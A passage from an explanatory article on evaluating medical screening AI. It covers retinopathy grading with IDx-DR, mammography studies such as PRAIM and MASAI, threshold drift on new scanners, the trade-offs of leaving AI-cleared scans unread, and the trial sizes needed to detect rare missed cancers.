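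### Counting the patients it couldn't grade

The accuracy figures for IDx-DR leave out 33 patients whose photographs the system couldn't grade. According to the experts, ten of them had more than mild disease. The table shows how including these patients changes the uncorrected figures.

| How the 33 ungradable patients count | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 173/198 = 87.4% | 556/621 = 89.5% |
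| As referred to a specialist | 183/208 = 88.0% | 556/644 = 86.3% |
| As sent home | 173/208 = 83.2% | 579/644 = 89.9% |
| As errors in either case | 173/208 = 83.2% | 556/644 = 86.3% |

Which row applies depends on what the clinic does with patients whose photographs are unreadable. If it refers them all, it catches all ten who have disease but also refers 23 people needlessly. If it sends them home without a result, ten more people have undetected disease.

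Another 40 patients had no complete expert grade. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that in the worst case, with the system wrong about all of them, sensitivity would fall to 80.7% and specificity to 89.8%.

Of the 73 patients missing from the main figures, 48% had cloudy lenses or lenses that nobody could grade, compared with 10% of the patients included. The trial found no significant difference by race, but 47% of the missing patients were Black, compared with 28% of those included. In a simple comparison of those two shares, a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand trials. Ungradable results can therefore be more common in some groups, even if the system is equally accurate for everyone it grades.

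Studies outside the trial have the same gap. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, every sensitivity and specificity fell when the researchers included patients with no photograph or an unreadable one. *Ocular Factors Affecting AI Diagnosis in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening for Resource-Limited Regions* covers 1,847 patients whom a Chinese programme screened in late 2024. The researchers excluded 99 patients who lacked the full set of photographs and a further 104 eyes with poor-quality images. This left 3,392 of 3,694 eyes, so about one in twelve is missing from the analysis. Such exclusions can distort comparisons between systems, as can leaving out benchmark answers that a judge did not grade.

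### Decision referral in mammography

In breast screening, researchers have tried systems that abstain when their confidence is low. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) called this decision referral in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. The system classifies mammograms as normal or suspicious only when its confidence is high, and refers the rest to radiologists.

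PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, tested a version of this in ordinary practice. It covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every mammogram independently, and if either found it suspicious, a group of radiologists decided whether to recall the woman. The AI system tagged the scans it rated least suspicious as "normal". If a radiologist judged a scan unsuspicious but the system rated it highly suspicious, the system issued a "safety net" warning that showed where to look again. It gave no verdict on the scans in between.

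The radiologists still read every scan, so PRAIM tested the system's verdicts as advice. The rates below are estimates after statistical adjustment.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 17.9% | 14.9% |

The system tagged 56.7% of all scans as normal and rated 1.5% suspicious enough for the safety net. In the AI group, radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 warnings, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

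The main weakness is that radiologists chose, scan by scan, whether to use the AI software. Some used it for scans the AI had tagged as normal and switched to their usual software for harder ones. The researchers adjusted for the AI tag and for which radiologists read each scan. Without this adjustment, the AI group had a higher recall rate (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4) and a smaller lead in cancer detection (6.4 per 1,000 against 6.0). The claim that AI found more cancers without more recalls therefore depends on the adjustment, which is supported by a check that found almost no effect from a made-up intervention.

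Detecting more cancers can also cause harm. Of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts. Some of these would never have become invasive, so finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment. False-positive rates don't include this harm because the diagnosis is correct.

MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, gives stronger evidence on missed cancers. It assigned almost 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to an AI system that sorted scans by risk. One radiologist instead of two could read the lower-risk scans, according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear scan and the next screening.

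HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports final results of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial met its goal of showing that AI was not appreciably worse, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The trial used one AI system and one type of scanner, and most of the radiologists were experienced.

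*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after Denmark's breast screening programme introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 scans, false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and reading work fell by a third. Because these figures compare the periods before and after the introduction of AI, other changes could explain part of the improvement.

### Fixing the operating point before a trial

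Abràmoff and colleagues locked IDx-DR, including its threshold, before they enrolled anyone, so that they could not choose a threshold that happened to do best in the trial. An outside company held the system and kept its maker from accessing it until the data were final.

The researchers also discussed the targets with the FDA in advance. The trial would succeed only if it could rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The researchers planned for a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5%, and the paper says the system exceeded both. The estimated sensitivity was 87.2%, but its 95% interval starts at 81.8%, so the trial didn't establish that the true value is above 85%.

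A locked threshold can still perform differently in new conditions. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached a sensitivity of 97% on laboratory images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the later drop in sensitivity partly to less experienced photographers and to a stricter reference standard, which used images covering more than twice as much of the retina.

PRAIM's developers set their thresholds on older German scans, aiming to tag 60% as normal and trigger the safety net for 1.5%. Like the percentile rule in Texas, this fixes how many cases fall in each group but not how many errors each group contains. The developers also updated the AI models three times during the study, so the results cover more than one version of the product.

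Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found that a threshold failed when they moved Google's system from old scans to live ones (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*). On 115,973 British mammograms, mostly from 2015 and 2016, the system would have recalled 6.5% of women, compared with 5.5% for the first human reader. They then ran it at two London screening services in 2023 and 2024, without letting it influence care.

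| AI recall rate (first human reader's in brackets) | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold set on old scans | 11.3% (3.8%) | 12.3% (5.3%) |
| After the threshold was raised | 6.7% (4.7%) | 10.0% (4.7%) |

The system still ranked scans as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 for telling breasts with cancer from those without, but the meaning of a given score had changed. New scanners were one likely cause. In the older data, the system recalled 6.3% of women scanned on one Hologic model and 10.9% of those scanned on its newer replacement. The patient mix and the human readers' habits had also changed.

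The researchers allowed a recall rate no more than 2 points above the first reader's. Resetting the threshold met this limit at the first service but not at the second. They used the recall rate because it is available within days, whereas learning which cleared women had cancer can take years. But a high recall rate could also mean that more women have cancer, and raising the threshold would then cause some of their cancers to be missed.

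Scans that the system can't process, such as those of women with breast implants, would still need two human readers, so a screening service would have to keep running its old procedure alongside the new one.

### Clearing scans that nobody reads

Most of the possible reduction in reading work comes from normal scans. Eisemann and colleagues recalculated PRAIM's results as if nobody had read the scans that the system tagged as normal. This would have reduced it by 56.7%. The estimated detection rate was still 16.7% higher than without AI, and the recall rate was 15.0% lower.

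The higher detection rate comes from cancers found in the other scans, so it isn't an argument for leaving scans tagged normal unread. A programme could have the safety net and still read every scan. If the scans tagged normal had gone unread, screening would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found among 154,891 such scans in the AI group.

Twenty may be too low an estimate, because these radiologists could see the tag and may have looked less carefully. In the comparison group, the system computed the same tags but didn't show them, and radiologists found 25 cancers in 107,164 tagged scans, or 23 per 100,000, compared with 13 per 100,000 in the AI group. Chance could explain much of the difference, since radiologists recalled a similar share of tagged scans in both groups, but the comparison group gives the fairer estimate.

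These figures allow a rough estimate of the reading time and false alarms for each cancer found. Radiologists using the AI software spent an average of 39 seconds on each scan tagged normal. With two readers per scan, finding one cancer took about 90 hours of reading and 45 false alarms at the rate in the comparison group, or about 170 hours and 94 false alarms at the rate in the AI group. A programme short of radiologists might find more cancers by spending those hours elsewhere, while one with enough radiologists might decide that finding a cancer is worth the time.

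In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) simulated two thresholds for Mirai, an open-source model that estimates cancer risk. They used 114,229 American mammograms, 864 of them from women diagnosed with cancer within a year. Nobody would read the scans that scored at or below the threshold.

| | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.20 |
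|---|---|---|
| Scans nobody reads | 36% | 75% |
| Cancers among them | 49 | 223 |
| Of these, cancers that radiologists had caught | 30 | 141 |
| False alarms avoided | 2,444 | 5,803 |
| Cancers that radiologists had missed in the remaining scans | 129 | 66 |

Only the cancers in the third row count as losses, because radiologists had already missed the others. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists with fewer scans to read, and more cancers among them, might catch some cancers they used to miss. If they caught 30% of those in the last row, the stricter threshold of 0.05 would cause no net increase in missed cancers, and the threshold of 0.20 would cause a net increase of 121.

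The case for the stricter threshold depends on the 30% figure, which is only an illustration. Radiologists would need to catch 23% of the 129 cancers to make up for the 30 lost. At a threshold of 0.20, even catching all 66 cancers would leave 75 more missed than before.

The threshold of 0.20 maximises J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). Bernstein and colleagues call it mathematically optimal, but J weights the two rates equally, and this sample has 131 healthy women for every woman with cancer. Maximising J therefore treats missing one cancer as no worse than reading 131 healthy scans, which would take about an hour and a half at the German pace. Few screening programmes would accept that trade-off. The cancer rate of 0.26% among the unread scans is also less reassuring than it looks, because the rate among all the women was only 0.76%.

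Bernstein and colleagues suggest that regulators could set the threshold at a level where the net number of missed cancers doesn't rise. That would require a local study of how radiologists perform on the scans that remain.

Other systems may offer a better balance between workload and missed cancers. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations. If radiologists read only the high-risk scans, human reading could fall by about 70%, and 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found could be missed. Like the American figures, these come from old scans, so they don't show how radiologists would behave.

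A more cautious option is to keep a person reading every scan, as MASAI did. Its first author, Jessie Gommers, said the trial doesn't support replacing health professionals with AI. Kelly and colleagues estimated that replacing the second reader with AI would cut total reading time by 32%. In their simulation, the human and the AI together missed 40 cancers that two human readers had caught, but detected 231 that the two had missed.

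### How large a study would have to be

A trial that relies only on follow-up to count rare missed cancers must be very large. At the rate in PRAIM's comparison group, leaving tagged scans unread would miss about 12 more cancers per 100,000 women screened. If all 12 became interval cancers, the Swedish interval cancer rate of 176 per 100,000 would rise by about 7%. A trial would need nearly 4 million women to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

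CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) describes a £10 million programme set to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. If it had two equal groups and Swedish cancer rates, a trial of that size could measure the change in interval cancers to within about 12% either way. That would be much more precise than MASAI, but still not precise enough to detect a 7% rise.

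Hiding the tags from radiologists is far more efficient, because each cancer they find in a tagged scan is one that automatic clearing would have missed. PRAIM found 25 cancers in 107,164 tagged scans, which puts the true rate between about 15 and 34 per 100,000. That is too few cancers to compare scanners, age groups or ethnic groups. Kelly and colleagues estimate that checking a system's sensitivity in one subgroup to within 5 percentage points takes 150–200 cancers found by screening. At the cancer rate in their data, that means roughly 20,000 to 26,000 scans per subgroup.

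Once a programme stops reading the cleared scans, it also loses this way of counting missed cancers. It could have radiologists read a random sample, as with other graders, but cancers are so rare among cleared scans that a sample of 10,000 would contain only two or three on average. If a new scanner doubled that rate, the programme might not notice for years.
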